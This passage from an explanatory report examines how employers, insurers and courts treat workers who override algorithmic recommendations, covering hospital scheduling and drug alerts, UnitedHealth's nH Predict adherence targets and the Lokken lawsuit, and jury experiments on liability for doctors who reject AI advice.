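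The composite nurse described by Wells and Park can't find anyone with the authority to change her schedule, which is a more basic problem. Their November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, draws on focus groups with nurses and on news and industry sources. This method can reveal that a problem exists, but it can't establish how many hospitals have it.

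HCA Healthcare, the largest US hospital chain, developed the scheduling system Timpani with the software company Palantir and has introduced it at about 130 of its 190 locations since 2023. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) summarises a Wired investigation of the system. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida and a leader in National Nurses United, requested 50 specific shifts over four months and received different ones more than half the time. Nurses told Wired that they now spend more time trying to trade shifts or appeal their schedules.

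HCA says that nursing leaders, not Timpani, make the final scheduling decisions. Even if that is true, the nurses' complaints could also be true. A manager with the final say over every schedule can still leave the software's version in place unless a nurse does the work of objecting.

### Reasons for rejecting but not for accepting

The UK Home Office uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend decisions or enforcement action against migrants. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain themselves when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. The campaign group obtained documents about the software after a year of freedom of information requests. The training materials mention recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and applications to the EU Settlement Scheme, through which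 EU citizens could apply to stay in the UK after Brexit.

Officials also have longer to change their decision after rejecting a recommendation than after accepting one, which leaves less time to correct a hasty approval. Privacy International argues that targets and backlogs will lead officials to approve recommendations without thinking. This is plausible, but the group offers no figures on how often officials reject recommendations or how long it takes to explain a rejection. If a few words are enough, as they were in Kentucky, the need to explain may not by itself deter many officials from rejecting a recommendation.

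Hospitals have much more experience with requiring reasons for overrides, mainly from drug alerts. When a doctor orders a medicine that could interact badly with another, the record system shows a warning and often asks for a reason if the doctor continues. Unlike the immigration software's recommendations, these alerts are usually easier to override than to accept, because overriding completes the order and accepting means starting again. Override rates can exceed 90 percent, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*.

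The reasons people give in these systems are often useless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overrides in two Saudi hospitals, where staff could choose from a menu of 11 options. They selected no reason for 37.7 percent of the overrides. They typed an explanation for fewer than 0.5 percent, and 68 percent of those entries were nonsense, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". The most common choice, at 43.3 percent, was "physician approved override", which records who took responsibility but not why the physician thought the alert was wrong.

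*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found similar habits on a smaller scale in US primary care. Clinicians chose "other" as the reason for 98 of 496 overrides, but wrote an explanation for only 18 of the 496. The most common reason, at 44 percent, was a promise to monitor the patient as recommended. Although clinicians had to choose a reason, reviewers still judged about a third of the overrides inappropriate.

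A menu of override reasons can also hide disagreement by not listing it as an option. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times. In 650 of those cases, they chose to repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. These are sensible steps, but a reviewer can't tell from them whether the clinician thought the advice was wrong. The 98 comments that users typed were more informative. In some, users objected to the recommendation itself, while in others they explained that the patient could not tolerate the drug or that another doctor was responsible for the problem. Clinicians also used a button to postpone the question until the next visit 182 times, so some of them avoided making a decision.

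The number of alerts probably explains much of this carelessness. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* describes a system that produced 39,286 alerts in less than a year, roughly one for every ten medication orders. Researchers checked 382 of them against patients' records and found only 28, or 7.3 percent, clinically relevant. They had selected drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share for all alerts may well be higher. But a doctor who has just dismissed a dozen irrelevant warnings is unlikely to write a thoughtful reason for overriding the next one. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts* describes how overriding can become automatic, so that clinicians miss alerts that could have prevented harm.

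Hospitals can't simply delete the alerts that people ignore. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support*, a review of ordering systems, says that designers often accept many false alarms to avoid missing a dangerous case, and that physicians disagree about which alerts would be safe to remove. Requiring a proper explanation for every override would also be impractical. If each of the 4.2 million overrides in the Saudi hospitals had taken ten extra seconds of thought, staff would have spent nearly 12,000 more hours on them.

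Employees can fill in a very easy override form without thinking, so the employer learns little from their answers. A form that takes real effort may get better answers, but some employees will accept a bad recommendation to avoid filling it in.

### What the paperwork is good for

The best argument for asking staff why they overrode a system is that they have information its designers need. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of medication safety, recommends a structured way to justify overrides because the answers can be used to improve the software. Ochsner's sepsis form collected this information fairly well. Its short list of reasons showed that most patients were already receiving care when staff declined the protocol.

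*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes alert faults that a few honest explanations could expose. One alert told physicians to verify a new patient's home medications, but appeared if they opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Another, meant for hospital admissions, appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the chart. A comment as short as "not my patient" would point to the problem. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* advises managers to look at the reasons for overrides and what happened to patients afterwards, instead of relying on a single rate.

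The reasons matter even more if an employer uses past overrides to adjust the software automatically. The review of ordering systems describes a machine learning program that predicted, with 91 to 96 percent accuracy, which alerts doctors would override. A hospital could use such a program to suppress those alerts, but the review warns that some of them might be important. Without reliable reasons, the program cannot distinguish alerts that doctors rightly dismissed from those they dismissed out of habit.

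Written reasons for overrides can also expose prejudice. Suppose a loan officer often overrides recommendations to reject, mainly for applicants from the officer's own social circle, and gives "good character" as the reason each time. A manager who reads a few dozen of these explanations can ask what the officer knew about the other applicants' characters. A biased person can learn to write a respectable reason, just as the judges described earlier cited risk scores when the scores supported what they already wanted to do. But favouritism is still harder to hide when overrides have to be explained.

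A note written at the time may also protect the employee later. If Hart's patient in Nevada had deteriorated without the fluids, a line in the chart about her dialysis catheter would have shown that he had a medical reason for refusing them. An entry such as "CCCC" would have made him look careless, even if his judgement had been excellent. Employees need time to write a useful note, and the quota may not leave them enough.

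Paperwork can be useful because it discourages people. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes a planned trial that will use it this way with primary care clinicians. When a patient has an elevated predicted risk of overdose, the record system will ask the clinician to justify starting an opioid after a year without one, ordering more than a set dose, or combining opioids with benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. The request is meant to make the clinician think twice about a dangerous prescription. An employer that demands a justification for every override also discourages overrides, whether or not it wants fewer of them.

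These benefits don't explain why accepting a recommendation should require no reason. The usual defence is that most acceptances are routine and the software can often supply the grounds for the decision. In the quota example, spending one more minute to explain each of the 135 acceptances would add two and a quarter hours to the day. If the quota stayed at 150 cases, the reviewer would then have time for only two overrides, so requiring a reason for acceptances could leave more of the software's mistakes uncorrected.

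But a wrong acceptance can do as much harm as a wrong override, and it is harder to find when only overrides must be explained. An auditor who receives 15 explained overrides and 135 unexplained acceptances will find weak reasoning only among the overrides, and the employee who disagreed most often will seem to have made the most questionable decisions. Generating explanations for the acceptances automatically would not solve this. Van Terheyden's denial letter contained a reason, that the test was not "medically necessary", but no doctor had needed to open his file to produce it.

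It would make more sense to ask for an explanation when a decision could do serious harm, whether or not the employee agrees with the software. The opioid trial roughly does this, since its questions depend on the patient's risk and the prescription. The Home Office's rule depends on disagreement instead. An official who rejects a recommendation to deport someone has to explain why, even though accepting a mistaken recommendation could lead to a wrongful deportation.

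## Adherence targets and discipline

A Home Office official who rejects a recommendation can at least give a good reason for it. Under an adherence target, an override counts against the employee even if it was correct and well justified.

The best-documented target comes from naviHealth, which manages patients' care after hospital for US health insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT used internal documents and interviews with former staff to reveal the target in a 2023 series, which the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints.

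### How a prediction became a deadline

The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to the US government's insurance for older and disabled people. Many need rehabilitation in a nursing home after a stroke, a fracture or an operation. Software called nH Predict compares each patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million earlier patients. It then estimates how much therapy and what help at home the patient will need, and how many days they will stay.

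In 2019, the estimate for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, was 16.6 days. Her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still couldn't dress herself or get to the bathroom alone. A judge later called that decision "at best, speculative".

An estimated discharge date is a prediction, and it becomes a recommendation only when someone treats it as the right date. Even if similar patients stay 17 days on average, some need much longer.

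Case managers, who were mostly nurses and therapists, ran the software, collected the medical records and told families the projected date. They then decided whether to press for more days or recommend that the insurer stop paying. One of naviHealth's physicians made the final decision on any denial. For a case manager, overriding the software meant supporting a stay past the projected date.

Several former employees told STAT that they had found the software useful, but complained that after the takeover, managers resisted extensions and questioned whether staff who kept asking for them needed retraining. One training document told case managers that if a nursing home thought a patient was unsafe to leave, they should point out that the projection already allowed for the severity of the illness and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company says the document was meant to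 draw out evidence for a longer stay.

### What 1 percent means in days

In 2022, naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3 percent of the projected days. In 2023, it cut the margin to less than 1 percent. The target applied to the total days across a caseload, not to each stay. In STAT's example, ten patients with a combined projection of 100 days could stay no more than 101 days in total. A case manager could keep one patient for an extra week if others left early enough to make up for it.

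| Projected stays | Extra days allowed at 3% (2022) | Extra days allowed at 1% (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| One patient, 17 days | 0.5 | 0.2 (about 4 hours) |
| Ten patients, 100 days in total | 3 | 1 |
| 27 patients, 17 days each | 13.8 | 4.6 |

The last row is close to a real caseload, since one case manager STAT observed had 27 patients, including a man with a broken shoulder who was projected to stay 17 days. A single difficult case could use up the whole allowance. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other providers, told Senate investigators about a patient whose nH Predict projection was 13.2 days but who had been prescribed intravenous medicine for another 16 days. At 1 percent, a case manager would need 1,600 projected days to absorb those 16, or about 94 patients with 17-day projections, unless some of the others left early.

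The 2023 target also counted "short stays", in which a patient goes home early by choice or soon returns to hospital. If a patient was projected to stay 17 days but relapsed and returned to hospital on the third, the case manager would presumably have had 14 days left to use for other patients' stays.

Even a case manager who made every decision correctly could easily miss the target. Suppose the projections are right on average, but the stays patients need vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days (an invented figure, though recovery times do vary widely). A case manager with 50 completed stays a month would exceed the 1 percent limit in about 44 percent of months by chance alone. Over a year of 600 stays, the chance of exceeding it would be about 30 percent, compared with 6 percent under the old 3 percent limit. The chance of exceeding the 1 percent limit would fall to 5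 percent only at about 6,000 stays.

A 1 percent margin might therefore make sense for a whole company, and a spokesperson told STAT that the target was based on company-wide data. But STAT found the target, written as a variance of "<1% overall", in a document listing one case manager's goals for the year. A presentation to a larger group also showed staff results against the target for each month. Staff met it early in 2023, but their variance drifted above 1 percent in the summer.

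### Accounts of discipline

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist in Georgia, said that naviHealth fired her in spring 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. The company had first put her on a performance plan. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. Her account is good evidence that the target counted against her, but it doesn't show that naviHealth would have fired her for that alone.

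Two other former case managers described the same pressure anonymously, and one said that staff had to make the predicted date happen "or there's consequences". Three people are a small sample, since the company now has about 2,000 case managers, whom it calls care coordinators, and unhappy former employees are more likely to talk to reporters. But the documents make their accounts more credible, as do internal messages from 2021 in which staff complained that physicians had cut off patients who still needed intravenous treatment.

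Lynch also said a supervisor told her too many of her patients were appealing. An appeal usually added several days to a stay, so a patient who exercised this legal right could make the case manager's results look worse. The company says it asked about appeals to find out what problems patients still had.

UnitedHealth denies that it rewards staff for using the software to deny care. It told STAT that it considers many aspects of an employee's work, and that a missed target would lead a supervisor to look more closely at why. That would be reasonable if supervisors accepted a patient's continued illness as an explanation. But former case managers said supervisors wanted to know what they could have done differently to get the patients out on time.

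### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after less than three weeks, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. His estate is the lead plaintiff in *Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a proposed class action filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023.

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth disciplines and dismisses employees who depart from nH Predict, even when a patient needs more care. It cites STAT for this, so the allegation adds no independent evidence. It goes further than STAT in claiming that the software replaced doctors' decisions and has a 90 percent error rate.

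The plaintiffs base that rate on their belief that over 90 percent of denials are reversed through internal appeals or hearings before federal administrative law judges. It cannot be the error rate of the software, or even of the denials. People who appeal are not a random sample of those denied, since they are more likely to have a strong case, a determined relative or a helpful nursing home. Some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal at all. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth usually doesn't contest the hearings, in which case a reversal is weak evidence about the merits. Their figure leaves out the quick reviews by outside contractors, in which several of the plaintiffs lost.

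The plaintiffs' claim that only 0.2 percent of patients appeal is weaker still, because it comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, Affordable Care Act marketplace plans. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) gives better figures for Medicare Advantage. In 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of denied requests for advance approval and won more than 80 percent of those appeals. From these figures alone, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10 percent, if insurers were right in every case that nobody appealed, to about 98 percent, if they were wrong in all of them. The figures also cover every kind of treatment, not just stays projected by nH Predict.

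UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, refused 8.7 percent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7 percent in 2022. These figures appear in CEPR's *Senate Report Shows How Medicare Advantage Giants Lie to Seniors*, which takes them from a Senate staff investigation, *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). They are poor evidence of the target's effect, because they count refusals made before care began, while the target concerned how long patients stayed once they were in a nursing home.

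UnitedHealth Group says nH Predict is a guide. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a tool that helps staff plan for a patient's discharge and choose dates for reviewing progress. Coordinators can approve a longer stay, but only physicians can deny one, and the company says the physicians apply Medicare's criteria without relying on the software. In Walter's case, a naviHealth physician cited the 16.6-day estimate when arguing that she no longer qualified, according to records STAT obtained, but this was before naviHealth began working for UnitedHealthcare.

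UnitedHealth argued that the coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant to the lawsuit because coordinators don't deny care. Physicians decide every denial, but they see only the cases in which a coordinator hasn't approved more days. The company has about 1,500 coordinators reviewing continued stays and 122 physicians, so a target that makes coordinators slightly less willing to approve days could send many more cases to the physicians.

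The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued by a magistrate judge in March, found the coordinators' records directly relevant. UnitedHealth must hand over documents about their evaluation, pay and discipline going back to November 2017, but the judge refused to order the release of disciplinary files for all naviHealth employees. The documents should show whether the target remained in place after 2023 and whether anyone lost a job or a bonus over it. They may understate the discipline, because the company says managers' notes and informal reprimands are not always in personnel files.

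The court has not yet decided whether the main allegations are true. In February 2025 it dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving contract claims mainly concern whether UnitedHealth broke a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. On September 1, 2026, the judge let UnitedHealth add a defence and told both sides to propose new deadlines (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The defence rests on the filed-rate doctrine, which can prevent customers from recovering money over prices that a regulator has accepted. It matters because the plaintiffs seek compensation for overpaid premiums (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026).

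In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask the court to certify a class, and a trial-ready date of December 2027. Those dates may now be later. Even a complete victory for the patients would not settle whether an employer may discipline staff for missing an adherence target, since no employee is suing.

### Measuring adherence without discipline

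Employers can measure adherence without threatening anyone. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied managers at the fashion chain Zara who received software recommendations for clearance prices. Across seven clearance campaigns, managers followed the advice more often when the software predicted that a product would sell out before the campaign ended. They seemed to pay more attention to unsold stock than to revenue. Zara then made two changes that drew their attention to revenue, and both adherence and revenue rose.

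Zara could find out whether following the software made money, because a clothing chain knows within weeks how much revenue a price brought in. Former naviHealth staff, however, said they often didn't know what happened to patients after the payments stopped, and a case manager's adherence figure could be excellent even if those patients were falling at home.

### Being required to use AI

Many office workers now face a different requirement, which is to use AI. In April 2025, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, published a memo telling staff that performance and peer reviews would include questions about their use of AI. In June, Business Insider reported that a senior Microsoft executive had asked managers to consider AI use when assessing employees. In August, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had fired engineers who had no good reason for not trying the company's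 AI coding tools. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Accenture had told senior staff that promotion to leadership would depend on regular use of AI, and was tracking how often some of them logged in.

A requirement to use AI may waste time, but it doesn't oblige workers to agree with the AI or penalise them for overriding it. A programmer who asks for a piece of code, finds a mistake and writes a better version by hand has still used the tool as required. If the employer measures use by counting log-ins, the count is the same whether the programmer corrects the mistake or accepts it.

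Whether rejecting AI suggestions hurts a worker's performance against a target depends on what the employer counts. In September 2025, Coinbase chief executive Brian Armstrong said that AI was writing about 40 percent of the company's daily code and that he wanted more than 50 percent by October, though people had to review it. Code that a reviewer rejects presumably doesn't count towards the total. If a manager made that goal an individual target, a programmer who rejected too many suggestions could miss it, much as a naviHealth case manager could miss a target by approving too many extra days of care.

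### Employers' reasons for targets

Employers have legitimate reasons for wanting staff to follow recommendations more closely. STAT reported that nursing homes had for decades kept patients as long as possible, and sometimes charged Medicare for unnecessary care. Most patients would also rather be at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. A case manager who deals with a frightened family without seeing the bill might well approve too many days. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that a penalty for disagreement could improve decisions in this situation.

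But a target discourages necessary days as well as wasteful ones, and an employer can't tell from the savings which it has removed. Patrick Conway, the executive in charge of naviHealth after the takeover, published a paper with colleagues in 2022 that reported average savings of more than 20 percent per episode of care. Discharging patients before they were ready would also save money. NaviHealth had published no study of how accurate its projections were, so outsiders could not check whether patients who left on the projected date were ready to leave. The insurer also gains from short stays, so it is a poor judge of how many days patients need.

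Consistency is a better argument for adherence targets. If two case managers have patients who seem similar, but one manager's patients stay a week longer, the employer should find out why. One manager may be careless, or may cover a nursing home with sicker patients. Comparing stays with the software's projections can show a supervisor where to look, but someone still has to read the charts. Medicare's test is whether the individual patient needs skilled care, and two case managers who applied it perfectly would often differ from the software by different amounts.

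A target can also make the software look more accurate than it is. If staff end stays on the projected day, the records will match nH Predict's projections. NaviHealth built its database from reports of earlier patients' care. If the company adds the shortened stays, later projections will probably be shorter too, and case managers will have to discharge patients even sooner to stay within 1 percent.

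## Legal liability when an override turns out wrong

A negligence claim requires that someone was hurt, so only overrides that went badly can lead to one, whereas a case manager can miss an adherence target without harming any patient. Such claims are uncommon but can be expensive. *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases over 30 years. Payments in radiology cases averaged $344,197 between 2010 and 2025. Insurers usually pay these sums, but doctors still worry about lawsuits. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which over 52 percent named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

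### What a patient has to prove

A patient who sues for negligence has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. The duty is rarely disputed once treatment has begun. To prove a breach, the patient must show that the doctor fell below the *standard of care*, which is the conduct expected of a reasonably competent professional. US courts traditionally defined this standard by custom, meaning what other physicians normally do, but some now ask what a reasonable physician would have done. Each side usually calls its own medical experts, and a jury decides which to believe.

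A radiologist who dismisses an AI's warning of a brain bleed has not breached the duty of care if a competent colleague could have read the scan the same way, because the AI's recommendation doesn't set the standard of care. But a record of the warning helps the patient's lawyer. If the radiologist argues that the bleed was too faint for most people to notice, the lawyer can reply that the software flagged it and that the radiologist had been told where to look. The record also helps to prove causation, because it shows that the warning arrived before the harmful treatment began. Some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the scan, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so a lawyer who obtains the images will see them too.

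Accepting a wrong recommendation can also lead to liability. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline US doctors, holds physicians ultimately responsible for their use of AI. It warns that physicians who follow an AI recommendation without a reason of their own may fall short of the standard of care, even if the patient does well. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than the software's vendor, the hospital or the regulator.

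A doctor can lose a lawsuit after accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation. Unless jurors blame doctors more for a wrong override than for a wrong acceptance, the law creates no pressure to accept.

### A chemotherapy dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment conducted in March 2020 with a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

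When the system recommended the standard dose, physicians who accepted the recommendation received an average rating of 5.77, and those who rejected it received 3.87. When it recommended five times the standard dose, the averages were 5.09 for accepting and 4.55 for rejecting. Participants were therefore slightly harsher on physicians who refused to give the unusual dose than on those who followed the AI and gave it. Legal scholars had predicted that doctors would be safest if they kept to standard care whatever the software recommended.

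Tobia and colleagues analysed only 1,356 responses, mostly because 693 people failed comprehension checks. The remaining groups ranged from 284 to 401 people, and this imbalance could have biased the comparison. But the results held when they put the excluded people back in.

American jurors have no medical training, and people with medical training might give less weight to an AI recommendation in the same case. In Germany, a court usually appoints an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides whether the doctor met the standard of care. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, therefore gave the chemotherapy case to 248 doctors at German university hospitals, 1,202 US adults and 1,358 German adults. They told participants to assume that the treatment had caused the harm, and collected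 the answers in 2023 and 2024.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI advice | Unusual dose, as AI advised | Unusual dose, against AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

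In 2020, among physicians who gave the same dose, those who went against the AI's advice scored 1.22 points lower, whichever dose it was. Giving the unusual dose lowered a physician's score by 0.68 points, whatever the AI had advised. Participants therefore put more weight on the AI's advice than on normal medical practice.

In the 2023 US sample, the penalty for going against the AI was only 0.42 points. As Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, the pattern was the same as in 2020, but the penalty had shrunk by about two thirds. Americans may have become more familiar with AI's mistakes. The two surveys also recruited people through different companies, so the fall may not reflect a change in public opinion.

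The German doctors were more lenient than the lay participants, but they too gave lower ratings to a colleague who rejected standard advice. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the doctors, like the public, considered both the AI's advice and standard practice. The evidence that standard practice mattered to them is weak, since they rated accepting the unusual dose as highly as accepting the standard one. A preference for following the AI would explain their answers about as well. The sample was also small, and university hospital doctors may have less experience testifying than court-appointed experts.

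In all four samples, a physician who rejected standard advice got the lowest rating. Physicians who rejected unusual advice were rated no lower, or only slightly lower, than those who accepted it. This is unfavorable for someone in Beebe's position, because a sepsis protocol is the standard response to a suspected infection. A nurse who refuses to start it goes against both the software and normal practice.

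### A missed brain bleed

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University and elsewhere studied a more common use of AI, reading medical scans, and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the figures. Participants acted as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed (652 participants) or a lung cancer (682), and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

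In one version of each case, the radiologist had no AI. In the others, an AI had either flagged the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

| What participants learned | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
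| The AI also missed it, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Although the radiologist made the same mistake in every version, the AI's flag raised the share of participants siding with the patient by about 17 percentage points in the brain-bleed case and 13 in the cancer case, compared with having no AI. In the brain-bleed case, 50 percent sided with the patient when the radiologist had agreed with the AI, and 73 percent did when the radiologist had overridden it. That gap is good evidence that the deviation penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model exists outside the model.

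These results also help interpret the chemotherapy studies. Tobia and colleagues described accepting standard advice as a way to reduce liability, but every physician in their experiment had received AI advice. They therefore couldn't tell whether following the AI reduced liability or rejecting it increased liability. Bernstein and colleagues included cases without AI and found no clear benefit from agreeing with it, since the drop from 56 to 50 percent could easily be chance. In radiology, at least, the difference seems to come mostly from a penalty for disagreement. If a bleed is on the scan, two readers who miss it are both wrong. A chemotherapy dose may be different because the choice depends more on judgement, and a second opinion could make it look more reasonable.

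### Telling jurors about false alarms

In the brain-bleed case, telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false alarms removed the penalty. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein explains this by saying that people tend to think "AI is magic" and are more sympathetic once they learn it makes mistakes.

That is plausible, but participants may have been too forgiving. If half of the flags are correct, a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a bleed, which is a very good reason for the radiologist to look at it carefully. Participants may have responded more to the general idea that AI is fallible than to the figure itself.

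Disclosing the same rate of false alarms helped less in the lung cancer case, lowering the share siding with the patient from 78.7 to 73.1 percent. With about 136 people in each group, a difference that small could be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that participants may have considered the severity of the outcome, since the cancer patient died.

A radiologist can use this defence only if someone has measured the tool's error rate. The federation recommends that hospitals give doctors performance reports on their AI tools, which could supply the figure. The figure should come from similar patients, because the share of flags that are false depends on how common the condition is. A high error rate helps the radiologist, and many hospital alerts are wrong far more than half the time, like the San Diego sepsis alert described earlier. But if a system's flags were correct 95 percent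 of the time, the patient's lawyer would want the jury to know.

### Reading the scan twice

A radiologist can also show that the override was careful. In March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues published a second experiment in *Nature Health* that reused the brain-bleed case. *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (American Journal of Managed Care, 2026) describes it. A 50-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor wants to give t-PA, a drug that can worsen bleeding in the brain, and orders a scan to rule out a bleed. The AI flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient gets the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

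In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI's result and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Of the 142 people who heard about the single reading, 106 (74.7 percent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9 percent) who heard about two readings. The true difference could plausibly be from about 11 to 33 percentage points, though even an 11-point reduction would be worthwhile.

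In *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, Carey points out that 52.9 percent is close to the 56.3 percent from the earlier experiment without AI. The second reading may therefore remove most of the penalty, although the two figures come from separate groups of participants. The radiologist rejected the AI's finding in both versions, so Carey's suggestion that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine can't be right. Participants more likely saw two readings as a sign of care, or gave the radiologist credit for forming an opinion before seeing the flag, but the experiment didn't test the reason.

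Reading every scan twice would take a lot of time. Ben Strong, chief medical officer of the radiology company vRad, told Carey that an average radiologist faces at least one malpractice claim per 100,000 scans, or about one every seven years. A one-minute second look at each of those scans would take nearly 1,700 hours in total. Many of the claims would also be unrelated to AI. Bernstein acknowledges the trade-off in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) and leaves the decision to each practice.

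A practice can save most of that time by asking for a second look only when the radiologist and the AI disagree. At vRad, the AI checks a scan after the radiologist has signed the report. If its findings differ from the report, another radiologist reviews the case and sends it back, but the original radiologist decides whether to change the report. This keeps the first reading independent and gives the radiologist a chance to correct a mistake. But a radiologist who overrides both the software and a colleague, and is wrong, would presumably get even less sympathy from a jury.

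### Correct overrides never reach a jury

In all of these experiments, something had already gone wrong. That is realistic, since a malpractice case requires an injury, but it gives jurors a misleading picture of overrides. Suppose an AI flags 200 scans for a brain bleed and half of the flags are false alarms. A radiologist correctly dismisses 95 of the 100 false alarms and wrongly dismisses two of the real bleeds. Of these 97 overrides, 95 were right, but a jury could hear only about the two that were wrong.

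If the radiologist had accepted those 95 false alarms instead of correctly overriding them, some stroke patients might have missed a drug that could have helped them. Few of those patients would sue, because it would be hard to prove that the drug would have worked. The lawsuits that reach court will therefore make overriding the AI look more dangerous than it is, and accepting its recommendation look safer.

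People who know how a case ended also tend to think the outcome was easier to foresee than it was. A participant who has just read that the patient had a bleed may struggle to see how anyone could have dismissed the warning. Every patient in the four experiments came to harm, so the results can't show how much of the penalty comes from hindsight.

Overriding may still be the legally safer choice for a doctor who is confident that the AI is wrong. Tobia and colleagues note that the risk of liability depends on the probability of harm and on how jurors react to it. In the brain-bleed case, jurors were about 1.46 times as likely to side with the patient after a wrong override as after a wrong acceptance. If we use that ratio as a rough guide, overriding lowers a doctor's risk of liability when it cuts the chance of harm by more than about 31 percent. A doctor who only slightly doubts a recommendation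 is legally safer accepting it.

Some radiologists seem willing to override AI despite the liability risk. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists about an AI tool for detecting brain bleeds. Only two said they trusted the tool when it conflicted with their first impression, and only 12 considered its false alarm rate acceptable. However, a radiologist who thinks a flag is probably false may still recommend another scan to be safe. Baird, quoted in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, argues that fear of liability encourages this kind of caution. Patients then undergo extra tests, which raise health care costs for everyone.

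### From an online survey to a courtroom

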